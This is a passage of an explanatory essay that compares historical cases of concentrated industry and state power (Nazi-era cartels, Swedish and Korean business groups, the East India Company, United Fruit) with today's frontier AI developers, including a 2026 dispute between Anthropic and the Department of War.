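A post in The Code, a newsletter, argues the opposite, that Anthropic's version of pacing would hurt the leading companies and help their challengers, including open models, because it would restrain only the very best models and leave others free to catch up. If so, pacing would shrink the capability lead that the argument about concentration of power starts from.

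But then the slowdown could not last long. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best ones by only about four months. If the leaders stopped just short of a dangerous capability and the others kept going at the same speed, open models would reach it about four months after the leaders would have. The delay might be longer, because challengers have less computing power and learn partly by copying the leaders, but Amodei hopes for a year or two.

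To get that much time, the limits would have to cover challengers as well. Cartels have the same problem and often solve it by excluding outsiders. A public limit on dangerous capabilities could instead apply equally to every developer and leave challengers free to improve until they reached it. They could catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI but not overtake them. Much would depend on who set the limit. Roosevelt had to approve every NIRA code, but the industries had helped to write the codes, and his approval did not stop them from fixing prices.

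## Industrial concentration and dictatorship in Germany, with Sweden and South Korea compared

The American experiment with legal cartels lasted only two years, but German courts had enforced cartel agreements since the nineteenth century. By 1930 Germany had about 2,100 cartels. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, he took over a thoroughly cartelised economy, and people have argued ever since about how much that helped him.

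Some claim that big business put Hitler in power. Others claim only that concentrated industry made it easier for him to turn his office into a dictatorship, whatever the industrialists wanted. A still bolder claim is that he would have failed to become dictator without concentrated industry. Writers who warn about large companies often shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs different evidence. For example, donations made before Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 can help show who put him in office, while later donations can show only who helped him stay there.

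### How German industry became concentrated

*De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane 2023) cites an estimate that Germany had 4 cartels in 1865, 300 in 1900, 1,000 in 1922 and 2,100 in 1930, a sevenfold rise between 1900 and 1930. Such counts are rough, and another scholar put the figure for 1925 at 3,000. A local agreement among a few brickmakers also counts the same as a national coal syndicate.

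Judges and officials encouraged the cartels. In 1888 Bavaria's highest court declared that prudent businessmen in a depressed industry ought to make cartel agreements. In 1897 the German Supreme Court upheld a cartel of Saxon wood-pulp makers. That same year the American Supreme Court rejected the argument that railroads needed a rate agreement to escape ruinous competition. During the First World War, the German government forced firms into cartels and managed their prices and quotas. A decree of 1923 explicitly recognized cartels in law. It also put them under official supervision and let members leave for good cause, but officials seldom used their powers.

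In the 1920s many industries moved from cartels to mergers. Chemical companies competed until 1904, then formed two cartels, and in 1925 merged into I.G. Farben. *Fascism and Monopoly* (Crane, 2020) gives the company's market shares in the 1930s as 100% for synthetic rubber, 90% for plastics, 75% for nitrogen and 64% for explosives. Even the lowest share would add 4,096 points to a market's HHI, more than twice the level above which American merger authorities now consider a market highly concentrated.

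### Whether big business put Hitler in power

American officials thought that industrial concentration had helped bring about the Nazi dictatorship. In 1945 the military government in the American zone set up a Decartelization Branch to break up the largest German companies. The Branch claimed in one report that by 1928 the heads of the main combines could dictate economic policy, and that companies such as Farben amounted to "an industrial dictatorship" able to reorganise the state. In another, it claimed that the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf had raised money for the Nazis through a levy on every ton of coal. The Branch had access to records the army had seized from the companies. But its staff were antitrust lawyers and investigators building a case, and few of them knew much German economic history.

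The historian Henry Ashby Turner reached nearly the opposite conclusion after years in German archives. In a 1969 article, *Big Business and the Rise of Hitler*, he wrote that most of big business's political money in the last years of the republic went "to the conservative opponents of the Nazis". His 1985 book, *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler*, dismissed the coal levy as a myth. Smith (2009), in *Henry Ashby Turner, Jr. (1932–2008)*, reports that scholars now accept the book's main thesis, that Hitler got comparatively little money from big business before he took power. Some business leaders became interested in the Nazis after the party's success in the 1930 election, but they spread their money among several anti-socialist parties. They gave to the Nazis mostly to strengthen the party's anti-socialist wing. These gifts peaked in the summer of 1932 and then fell steeply.

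Industrialists had good reason to distrust the Nazis. The party's 1920 programme called for trusts to be nationalised, and its anticapitalist speeches became more strident as it competed for votes in the Depression. The party also didn't need industrialists' money. *Tim Wu's Bad History* (Stapp, 2019) quotes several historians to show that the Nazis lived on membership dues, newspaper subscriptions and admission fees to their meetings. Police in the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel region, investigated the party's finances in 1931 and found no evidence of significant gifts from big business.

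In January 1932 Hitler spoke to about 650 members of the Industry Club in Düsseldorf. Accounts of a triumphant reception all come from a single memoir by the Nazi press chief Otto Dietrich, who admitted after the war that the collection at the door had raised insignificant sums. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had supported the party since 1923, claimed that large contributions followed. But that spring most business leaders supported President Paul von Hindenburg for re-election against Hitler. Prominent industrialists, including Krupp, the head of the armaments firm, donated several million marks to Hindenburg's campaign.

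A few businessmen did try to make Hitler chancellor. According to the left-wing Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, Thyssen, the former central banker Hjalmar Schacht and others petitioned Hindenburg to appoint him on 19 November 1932. Two weeks later Hindenburg appointed General Kurt von Schleicher instead. Hitler got the post in January because Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, negotiated a coalition with him and persuaded Hindenburg to accept it. Papen and Hitler held one of their early meetings at a banker's house, but Turner thought that big business as a whole only watched.

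In *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, Schönbach (2024) argues that Turner misjudged the coal industry because important archives were still closed to him, and that coal companies financed the Nazi Party, its newspapers and its election campaigns between 1926 and 1933. If he is right, some industrialists gave far more than Turner believed, but that wouldn't show that their money made Hitler chancellor. Hitler's party had lost 34 seats in the November 1932 election, and he came to office through an agreement among a few politicians.

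Hitler seems to have thought of business mainly as an obstacle. Otto Wagener, his economic adviser, recalled him saying that he could not win office against the businessmen's opposition and so had to keep his economic plans secret. Wagener wrote this from memory in a British internment camp about fifteen years later, so the wording can't be trusted, but Turner, who edited the memoirs, considered them valuable evidence, as did a 1985 article in The New York Review of Books. If Wagener's account is broadly right, industrialists may have had enough influence to block Hitler even though they lacked the will or ability to install him.

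Concentration may also have helped Hitler by causing resentment. Turner found much more support for him among small businessmen, who felt trapped between the cartels and the unions. The historian George Hallgarten thought that monopoly prices, and the pressure they put on small competitors, created the conditions for mass fascism. This could be true even if no cartel gave the party money. But the Depression was ruining small firms at the same time, and it is difficult to tell how many of their owners voted for Hitler because of the cartels rather than the slump.

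### The meeting of 20 February 1933

Three weeks after Hitler became chancellor, Hermann Göring invited 27 leading industrialists to his residence in Berlin. Hitler told them that private enterprise could not survive under democracy and that only his party could save them from communism. After he left, Göring asked them to pay for the campaign for the 5 March election, which he said would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. Schacht then asked for three million Reichsmarks, a quarter of it for the Nazis' conservative allies.

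Crane writes that Schacht collected the three million. Stapp says that only two million came in before the election and that only two-thirds of this was spent. Farben paid RM 400,000, apparently the largest single gift, on 27 February. A fire destroyed the parliament building that day, and the government used it as a pretext for suspending civil liberties.

Hitler already held office, so the meeting cannot have put him there. It probably did little to win the election either, if the Nazis and their allies had money left over. Göring controlled the police of Prussia, Germany's largest state, and the government was arresting its Communist opponents during the campaign. Even so, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote and needed their allies for a majority. The donors' attitude may have mattered more than their money, since they gave after being told plainly that there would be no more elections.

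Historians disagree about whether the donors paid willingly. Thomas Childers describes the gifts as political extortion more than enthusiastic backing, though he agrees that the money helped Hitler consolidate his rule.

### What investors expected

Ferguson and Voth, in *Betting on Hitler* (2008), collected monthly share prices for 751 companies on the Berlin stock exchange and asked whether those with links to the Nazis did better once Hitler took office.

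They first identified businessmen with such links. A man qualified if he or his firm had given money to the party, to Hitler or to Göring, or if he had given political support at an important moment, for example by signing the petition to Hindenburg or by joining or financing a group that advised Hitler on economic policy. Donors at the meeting of 20 February also qualified. A company counted as connected if one of these men sat on its management board or its supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. By this definition 115 companies, about one in seven, were connected. They were mostly large and together made up more than half of the stock market's value.

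| | Connected | Unconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the sample | 119 | 670 |
| Average market value of the company | RM 42.3 million | RM 8.4 million |
| Return, November 1932 to January 1933 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Return, January to March 1933 | 0.072 | 0.002 |

The returns are in logarithms, so 0.072 means a rise of roughly 7%. Before Hitler took office, both groups were recovering from the Depression at about the same pace. Over the next two months, the connected companies gained and the others hardly moved.

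Ferguson and Voth conclude that connections raised returns by 5% to 8%. The gap remained when they compared companies of similar size in the same industry and region, and when they accounted for which firms could expect rearmament orders. Leaving out every company whose only link was the February meeting reduced it to 6.5%. It was still 5.7% under a much stricter definition of a connection, which also excluded several businessmen whose support for the Nazis is disputed by historians.

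These results show that investors expected the new government to favour its friends. They do not show that those friends had brought it to power. Suppose a connected company would be worth a fraction g more if the Nazis stayed in office, and investors put the chance of that at p. If the company would otherwise be worth V, its value is

V × (1 + pg)

If g is 10% and p rises from 20% to 90%, the value goes from 1.02V to 1.09V, a rise of about 7%. The result is the same whether the company's donation was decisive, useless or extorted, so a rise in the company's shares doesn't show that its donation had any effect.

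The timing also fits changing expectations of Nazi rule. Connected companies did unusually well in the summer of 1932, when the Nazis had their best election result so far and Hitler was negotiating for a place in government. They lost part of this gain in the autumn after the talks failed. In 1933 most of the rise came between 10 February and 10 March, as it became clear that the regime would last.

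Farben's market value rose to RM 1,190 million by March, and Ferguson and Voth attribute about RM 86 million of this to its Nazi connections. That is 215 times the RM 400,000 it donated in February, which suggests that investors were valuing its whole relationship with the Nazis and not just what the donation had bought. Part of the gain may also reflect fear. If investors expected the government to punish companies that stayed away from the Nazis, connected companies would do better by comparison even if they received no favours.

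The study challenges one part of Turner's account, finding that links between large companies and the Nazis were more common than he suggests, at least when supervisory boards are included. But a single well-connected director could link several companies to the Nazis, so the number of connected companies does not show how many decided to support Hitler.

### How concentrated industry may have helped Hitler stay

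Hitler's position was weak at first, because Nazis held only 3 of the 11 cabinet posts and President Hindenburg still commanded the army. The Enabling Act of 23 March 1933, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament, passed only because other parties voted for it. The regime banned those parties in July. Hindenburg died in August 1934, and that month soldiers swore an oath of loyalty to Hitler himself. Crane accepts that most large companies did not support Hitler before 1933, but argues that concentrated industry helped him during the year and a half it took him to become a dictator.

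Part of Crane's explanation is that monopolists could offer the regime money from their profits, and the regime could offer to protect those profits and increase them through rearmament. In a market of a hundred small firms, no single firm would have much to give. The regime would also find it harder to keep a promise of high profits, because competition would erode them unless the government suppressed some of the firms.

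It is uncertain whether the trade depended on monopoly. When Ferguson and Voth ranked companies by market value, the gains from connections were slightly larger outside the biggest fifth (8.5%) than within it (6.6%). When they ranked companies by assets, the gains were about twice as large for the 200 largest as for the rest. The machinery industry was far from a monopoly, with 66 companies in the sample, yet its connected companies gained much more than the others. However, only six machinery companies were connected. Monopolists could offer the regime more, but investors evidently thought that other firms could benefit too.

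Fear of communism was also a motive, and it would have given even companies in competitive industries a reason to deal with Hitler. Companies from regions with a large Communist vote were more likely to have Nazi connections.

Large companies also gave the regime an organisation it lacked. Farben employed 120,000 people and owned several newspapers. On May Day 1933 it lined up its workers to hear Nazi speeches, and from that August Krupp dismissed workers who would not give the Nazi salute. Because a few managers directed so many people, the regime could reach whole industries by winning over or frightening those managers. It later gave industrialists government titles, making the head of Farben, for example, National Deputy for Chemicals. An American War Department study concluded that the Nazis had built their own army, police and spy system but were economically "helpless" without the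 companies' managers.

Cartels, by contrast, were useful because they already had offices, quotas and detailed information about their members. A decree of 15 July 1933 let the economics minister create compulsory cartels and force outsiders to join existing ones. In 1936 another decree made the cartels part of the state's administration and required official groups to keep secret registers of their members and duties. Cartels that firms had formed to keep prices up thus became a way for the state to tell them what to produce.

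Many cartel members were small or medium-sized, so this mechanism did not depend on giant firms. Crane (2018) asked in *Antitrust and Democracy* whether the danger in Germany came from companies' size or their market power. His later work suggests that the danger from the cartels came from collusion. A hundred independent firms that rely on one sales office are almost as easy to command as one big company.

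Crane also suggests that power became concentrated inside the companies, as it did in the state. In 1937–38 Farben absorbed 46 largely autonomous subsidiaries, shrank its board and stopped showing it financial reports. In 1943 Hitler put Krupp entirely under the family's control by special decree. After such changes, a manager who objected to an order would have had fewer colleagues who knew about the order and could support him.

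Most of the evidence about internal checks dates from after August 1934, when Hitler's dictatorship was complete. The changes at Farben and Krupp therefore cannot have helped him become a dictator, though they may have made his rule more effective. The same is true of the 1936 decree and of the regime's use, as Crane argues, of German companies' agreements with foreign rivals to delay American work on war materials such as synthetic rubber. The donations, the May Day rallies and the first compulsory cartels came early enough to have helped him gain power. In *Democracy and Monopoly in Governments, Markets, and Firms*, Crane (2020) cautioned that he was "very far" from a strong empirical claim about how power in markets, governments and firms is related.

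### The case against blaming concentration

Stapp's critique was a reply to Tim Wu, a law professor who had argued that economic concentration makes a country vulnerable to dictatorship. Stapp relies mostly on evidence that big business opposed Hitler until 1933. That is good evidence against the claim that monopolists financed Hitler's rise, but not against Crane's argument, which concerns the period after Hitler became chancellor. Stapp himself accepts that there is some evidence that concentration helped Hitler consolidate power.

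A better objection is that Hitler also took control of parts of society that were not concentrated. The regime dissolved the unions in May 1933, and in September it put German agriculture, with its millions of farms, into one compulsory organisation that set prices and quotas. If it could bring farmers under control within eight months of taking power, concentrated ownership was not essential for controlling an economy quickly. Crane similarly concedes that the Nazis could possibly have created cartels from scratch, though he thinks the existing ones saved them a great deal of time.

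Industry and the regime also shared only some of their aims. *Industry and Politics in the Third Reich* (1985), a study of the Ruhr coal industry, found that its managers cooperated with the regime as far as doing so served their own interests. They did not design the regime's economic strategy, but they were not helpless victims either.

It is plausible that concentrated industry made Hitler's task easier, and some evidence supports this. How much easier is unknown, because the regime also had the police, the party's own armed men and emergency powers. Nobody has found a way to estimate how much longer the regime would have needed if German industry had been competitive.

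### Sweden and the Wallenberg group

Nobody can rerun history to check whether Hitler would have failed without concentrated industry, and other countries can test only the general rules behind that claim. Stapp quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who lists other dictatorships, including China, Albania and Cambodia. Albania and Cambodia had hardly any large industry when their dictators took over, so industrial concentration is not necessary for dictatorship in general. Sweden helps to test whether it is enough to produce one.

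The Wallenberg family's business group grew out of Stockholms Enskilda Bank, which André Oscar Wallenberg founded in 1856. It came to control or strongly influence many of Sweden's largest manufacturers, including the telephone maker Ericsson, the bearing maker SKF and the electrical company ASEA. A widely repeated estimate is that in the 1970s its companies employed about 40% of Sweden's industrial workforce and made up about 40% of the Stockholm stock exchange's value.

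The family did this with much less than 40% of the capital, because Swedish companies can issue shares with different voting rights. At Ericsson, a B share long had only a thousandth of the vote of an A share. Suppose a company has 100 A shares and 900 B shares on those terms. The A shares have 100 votes and the B shares have 0.9 in total, so an investor with 40 A shares owns 4% of the company but has almost 40% of the votes.

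Sweden remained a democracy, although it also had a severe depression, with almost a quarter of its union members out of work in 1933. In May of that year, when Hitler was dissolving the German unions, Sweden's Social Democratic government agreed to support higher farm prices in return for the farmers' party's support for public works. The Social Democrats led nearly every government from 1932 to 1976, although most industrialists would have preferred another party in power.

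Money did not always bring influence in Sweden either. In 1932 the prime minister, Carl Gustaf Ekman, had to resign after it emerged that he had accepted money from Ivar Kreuger, whose match company had monopolies in many countries. In 1983 business groups brought tens of thousands of people onto the streets of Stockholm to oppose a plan to transfer part of companies' profits to funds in which the unions would have a large say. Parliament passed a weaker version anyway, and a later government abolished the funds after winning an election.

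Sweden shows that a country can have very concentrated ownership for generations without losing its democracy. But it differed from Germany in many other ways. It had not lost a war, its unions and employers learned to bargain with each other, and the Wallenberg group was smaller in the 1930s than it later became. Sweden is also not a direct test of Crane's argument. No would-be dictator ever took office there, so nobody knows whether the Wallenberg companies would have served one.

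### South Korea and the chaebol

South Korea had dictators while its industry was becoming concentrated. General Park Chung-hee seized power in 1961, and his government soon arrested leading businessmen on charges of making illicit fortunes. It released them after they agreed to build factories the government wanted. It also nationalised the commercial banks, which gave it control over who could borrow.

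Park used this control to build up the chaebol, family-run business groups such as Samsung and Hyundai. Firms that met export targets, and later those that entered industries such as steel and shipbuilding, could borrow very cheaply. As a made-up example, a firm that borrows 100 million won at 9% repays 109 million after a year. If prices rise 15% in that year, the repayment is worth only about 95 million in the original money, so the government has in effect given the firm about 5 million won. Firms without such loans could hardly compete.

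The sales of South Korea's ten largest chaebol rose from about 15% of national output in 1974 to about 67% in 1984, according to a widely cited estimate. Sales overstate a company's share of output, as they do for AI developers, but the increase was still large. The dictatorship already existed and created this concentration, though someone comparing countries in 1984 might have concluded that concentrated industry had led to the dictatorship.

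The government could also destroy the business groups it had built. In 1985 Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, had the banks cut off credit to Kukje, one of the country's ten largest groups, and it broke up. Many Koreans believed that its chairman had offended Chun by donating too little money. The other groups had good reason to keep paying, so their donations are weak evidence of whether they wanted the dictatorship. The same is true of the German gifts of 1933.

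Concentrated industry is not enough to keep a dictatorship in place, as South Korea shows. In June 1987 enormous protests forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections, and the country held one that December. The chaebol were then near the height of their importance, and they stayed intact after the transition to democracy.

The chaebol kept a great deal of political influence afterwards. They have been able to buy favours from elected governments, but not to decide who governs. Courts convicted Chun and his successor, Roh Tae-woo, of taking huge bribes from the chaebol, and later presidents pardoned several convicted chaebol leaders. But when Chung Ju-yung, the founder of Hyundai, ran for president in 1992, he received only about 16% of the vote. Elections have kept removing governments, and President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024 failed within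 hours.

In both Germany and South Korea, companies owed much of their position to the state, which gave rulers power over them. German courts and ministries had encouraged cartels for half a century, and industry was already highly concentrated when Hitler took over. The number of cartels rose further under the Nazis, to about 2,500 in 1943. In South Korea, by contrast, most of the growth of the chaebol came after Park's coup.

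### Which mechanisms could apply to AI companies

The German case suggests that a company can help a dictatorship without having planned it. Farben's management did not want Hitler in 1932 but worked closely with him a few years later. An AI company that sincerely opposed an authoritarian politician during an election might still cooperate once he was in office and could offer it contracts, permits for data centres or relief from state laws.

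Having many competing AI companies would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose each frontier developer has a 20% chance of agreeing to help a would-be dictator, regardless of what the others do. If he needs only one willing supplier, his chance of finding one is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

where n is the number of developers. That is 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. If he needs all of them, the chance is 0.2ⁿ, which is just under 1% with three and almost zero with ten. Concentration therefore helps him when he needs the cooperation of a whole industry, as the Nazis did for rearmament. When a single company's systems would be enough, more competition makes it easier for him to find one. In practice the companies' decisions would affect one another, since a developer may give in because it expects a rival to take the contract.

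AI companies have far fewer employees than Farben had, so assembling their workers to hear speeches would achieve little. Their reach comes from the people and institutions that use their systems. Google's Gemini app, for example, has a billion users. A government that could decide how such an app answers political questions would have a more useful tool than Farben's newspapers, particularly if users didn't know it had intervened. Government departments that relied on the same few models might also struggle to refuse an order that a supplier had agreed to carry out.

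Germany's compulsory cartels are a warning about industry bodies with good purposes. The White House Accord of 2026 is voluntary, and a company can leave it. A later government might make membership compulsory and require companies to share incident reports, lists of their most powerful models and the names of customers with special access. Safety regulators would need much of this information, but so would a ruler who wanted to control the industry. The Nazis needed the cartels' registers, which were secret, for the same purpose. It would therefore matter whether courts and parliament could see how officials used the information.

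Internal checks could matter more at AI companies than they did at Farben, because a small group can change how a model behaves without hiring or persuading many people. Protests by OpenAI employees helped stop a political donation that the company's president had planned. But security rules that restrict who may see a company's most dangerous work can also hide an abuse from employees who might protest. The outside evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed might partly make up for this, if they kept their access even when the government wanted something hidden.

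Antitrust law offers less protection than the German case might suggest. Crane notes that most of the conduct that concentrated German industry in the 1920s, chiefly cartels and mergers, would now be illegal, so he doubts that preventing a repeat would require much stricter law. But Nvidia and TSMC reached their positions in AI chips mainly by growing faster than their rivals, and there are few frontier developers largely because training models is expensive. US antitrust law does not prohibit a company from becoming dominant in these ways. Other laws, such as those on government contracts, military procurement and the control of emergency powers, would have to prevent such a company from serving a dictator.

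## Companies that ruled territory or helped remove governments

I.G. Farben served a dictatorship, whereas the East India Company itself ruled much of India for almost a century. The United Fruit Company, an American banana exporter, played a disputed part in the overthrow of Guatemala's government in 1954. The East India Company and United Fruit are obvious precedents for those who fear that AI developers could overpower governments, but the two companies had different kinds of power.

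A company with influence can change some of a state's decisions, as Standard Oil tried to do in Ohio. A company can make a state dependent on it by supplying something the state can't quickly replace. A company that rules territory collects taxes, judges disputes and uses force itself.

A supplier's power over a state depends on what the state would lose by switching. Suppose a ministry loses $50 million for every month it goes without a computer system, and would need six months and $100 million to install another. Losing its supplier would cost it $400 million, so it might accept any terms that cost less. If a rival's system could be running in a month at the same price, the loss would fall to $150 million. Unlike ordinary customers, a state can also seize the system or punish the supplier.

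### How the East India Company came to rule

In 1600 Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to judge its employees, raise soldiers and make war on non-Christian rulers. But for its first century and a half it mostly traded from coastal settlements with the permission of Indian rulers. It lost a war against the Mughal Empire in the late 1680s and had to apologise and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees.

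The East India Company began to conquer large territories only after the Mughal Empire had broken up into competing states. In 1757 Robert Clive, with about 3,000 men, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had conspired with Bengali bankers and one of the ruler's commanders, whose troops stood aside during the battle.

After the company won another victory in 1764, the emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. In September 1765 Clive told the directors to expect 25 million rupees a year. He set aside 6 million for the army and administration, 4.2 million for Bengal's nominal ruler and 2.6 million for the emperor. That left 12.2 million rupees, or about £1.65 million.

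The company could now pay its soldiers from taxes and use them to conquer more taxpayers. These commonly cited figures leave out its European troops:

| Date | Indian soldiers | Yearly revenue in India |
|---|---|---|
| 1763–65 | about 18,000 | £3.4 million (Clive's forecast) |
| 1805 | about 154,000 | about £15 million |
| 1857 | about 230,000 | over £30 million |

At first Indian deputies collected the taxes. In 1772 the company took over collection and set up its own district courts, so by then it was taxing, judging and using force.

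### Why London could not control it, and what changed

A letter from Calcutta took about six months to reach the East India Company's directors in London. If a governor started a war in January, the directors heard about it in July, and their order to stop arrived the following January, by which time he had usually won or lost.

The company also had allies in Parliament. Dozens of members owned its shares or had made money in India, and Clive had a seat. In 1783 the government proposed a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and the company campaigned against it. The bill passed the House of Commons but failed in the Lords after King George III let it be known that he would regard its supporters as enemies.

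Debt gave Parliament its first real hold over the company. The surplus Clive had promised went to military costs and private fortunes. A parliamentary inquiry found that Indian rulers had given the company's men more than £2 million in presents between 1757 and 1765. Employees sent their fortunes home by paying money into the treasury in Calcutta in return for bills that the London office had to pay. More than £1 million of these bills came due at about the same time. The company was also paying its shareholders a dividend of 12.5% and the government £400,000 a year. A famine in 1769–70 had killed a large part of Bengal's population, perhaps millions of people, while the company kept tax collections high.

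In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act. The act named a governor-general and council for Bengal, created a royal court in Calcutta and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about India. The India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control of government ministers and advisers, which could give the company orders on war, revenue and administration. The directors kept control of the company's trade and the right to hand out jobs.

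The House of Commons impeached the first governor-general, Warren Hastings, for corruption and oppression. The Lords acquitted him after a trial that lasted from 1788 to 1795, but the scandal had kept the company's conduct in India a public issue for years.

These laws did not stop the conquests. Parliament declared in the 1784 act that expansion in India was against the nation's wishes, yet Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, fought wars across the subcontinent and ran up large debts before London replaced him.

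The company's greatest weakness was its charter, which came up for renewal about every 20 years. British merchants wanted a share of its business, and in 1813 Parliament opened trade with India to them. In 1833 Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with China, including tea, and made the company stop trading altogether, but the company went on governing its territories for another 25 years. In 1857 much of its Bengal army rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the territories to the Crown.

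Company rule ended 85 years after the Regulating Act, even though Parliament had the legal right to act all along. Power passed from the company to a foreign government, and Indians gained no vote. A state that nationalised a dominant AI developer could likewise remove the company's power without spreading it more widely.

### United Fruit and the coup in Guatemala

Guatemala depended on United Fruit, though the company never ruled it. The company was the country's largest landowner and private employer, and it controlled the main Atlantic port and, through an affiliate, nearly all the railways. Most of its land was uncultivated. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz, elected two years earlier, signed a land reform that took unused land from large estates and paid the owners the value they had declared for tax.

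The company had declared a low value. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer report that the government offered about $3 an acre for one large tract, while the US State Department demanded about $75 on the company's behalf. In August 1953 President Eisenhower's administration authorised a covert operation against Árbenz. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) organised a force of a few hundred exiles, which invaded in June 1954. Árbenz resigned within ten days, after his army's officers declined to fight for him.

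Schlesinger and Kinzer stress United Fruit's lobbying. The company hired the publicist Edward Bernays, who took American journalists on tours of Guatemala and encouraged them to write about the communist threat. It also had connections to senior officials. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had worked at a law firm that represented the company, and his brother Allen ran the CIA.

Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope* (1991), puts much more weight on anticommunism. He shows that Árbenz was close to Guatemala's small communist party, whose leaders helped design the land reform. One of them, José Manuel Fortuny, told Gleijeses, "They would have overthrown us even if we had grown no bananas."

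In Bolivia, by comparison, a revolutionary government nationalised the largest tin mines in 1952 and began a land reform in 1953, but American officials decided that it was not communist and sent it aid. The mines belonged mainly to Bolivian families, though, so Washington had less American property to defend. United Fruit did not get everything it wanted from the Eisenhower administration. Less than a week after Árbenz resigned, the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against the company, which later had to give up part of its banana business.

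On this evidence, United Fruit could not have ordered the coup by itself, but it may have made the coup more likely by persuading officials and journalists that a dispute over land was part of the Cold War. Nobody can cleanly separate officials' desire to protect the company from their opposition to communism, since they treated the seizure of the company's land as evidence of communism.

### Share prices around secret decisions

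Dube, Kaplan and Naidu (2011), in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied companies that had lost property to foreign governments and stood to get it back if an American-backed coup succeeded. They used declassified documents to date the top-secret meetings where officials authorised the coups. They then measured the companies' abnormal returns, the part of a change in share price that the wider market doesn't explain.

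For a company that had lost all its property, the authorisation of a coup raised the share price by an average of 9% over four days and more than 13% over 16 days. The authorisations accounted for more of the total gain than the coups themselves. The operations against Cuba, which were badly planned and widely known, had no such effect.

Under the formula used for the Nazi-connected companies, if a successful coup would make a company worth 50% more, a 9% rise means that investors' estimate of the chance of a successful coup went from, say, 10% to about 29%. Investors must therefore have learned something from a secret decision. The prices suggest that people with access to the government's secrets had close ties to investors, but they don't show who leaked the decision or whether any of the companies had asked for a coup.

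### The company's zones in Costa Rica

United Fruit also held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984, where it did some of the work of a local government. *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* (Méndez and Van Patten, 2022) compares households just inside the concession's boundary with households on similar land just outside it. In 1973, those inside were 26% less likely to be poor. The gap narrowed by 63% over the next three decades.

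The company had built schools, hospitals and housing because, according to its own documents, it needed to attract and keep workers. Méndez and Van Patten found that it invested more where workers could more easily move elsewhere, so its spending on them depended partly on their ability to leave.

This result is compatible with the account of the coup in Guatemala. A company can raise living standards around its plantations and still seriously harm a country's politics, and a comparison of neighbouring households can't measure that harm. The result also comes from a country whose government survived. Guatemala had a civil war from 1960 to 1996, which many historians trace partly to the coup.

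### What AI developers have and lack

AI developers have no territory or army. They set rules for their customers, but their main penalty is cutting off service. The East India Company funded its army by taxing people who couldn't refuse, and no developer has the power to tax. A developer could use force without raising an army only if its systems could do soldiers' work, which is the premise of warnings about AI-enabled coups.

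AI developers' position is much closer to that of an irreplaceable supplier. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable AI infrastructure could use it to dictate terms to governments and resist regulation.

Police can reach a frontier developer's staff and offices, unlike the East India Company's men in Calcutta. But officials may still learn too late what a developer is doing, because the developer sees its unreleased models before they do. The lead in published models has typically changed hands about every seven weeks, so it might change seven times during a year-long inquiry. AI developers have no charter that expires, so a legislature that wants to change their position has to pass a new law, whereas Parliament only had to wait for the East India Company's charter to run out.

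### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a dispute between the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, tested which could compel the other. The Department of Defense had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

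According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days on 24 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

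Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that relied on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, but the company had no technical means of stopping one. Once the department had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it, shut it down or see what the department asked it to do. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. The closest thing to a veto was, by the department's account, an offer to consider exceptions if officials called Anthropic in real time. A commander might reasonably object to making that call during a war, but he could also have gone ahead without it and left any legal dispute for later.

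Claude was hard to replace quickly, but not indispensable. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time the ban began. Yet the military used Claude in its operations against Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, officials were also talking with Anthropic about how to use its new Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws.

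### Two courts and an unfinished case

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his negotiator had written to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Her ruling still allowed the department to stop buying Claude.

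The second case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas a suspension would have judges managing the supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

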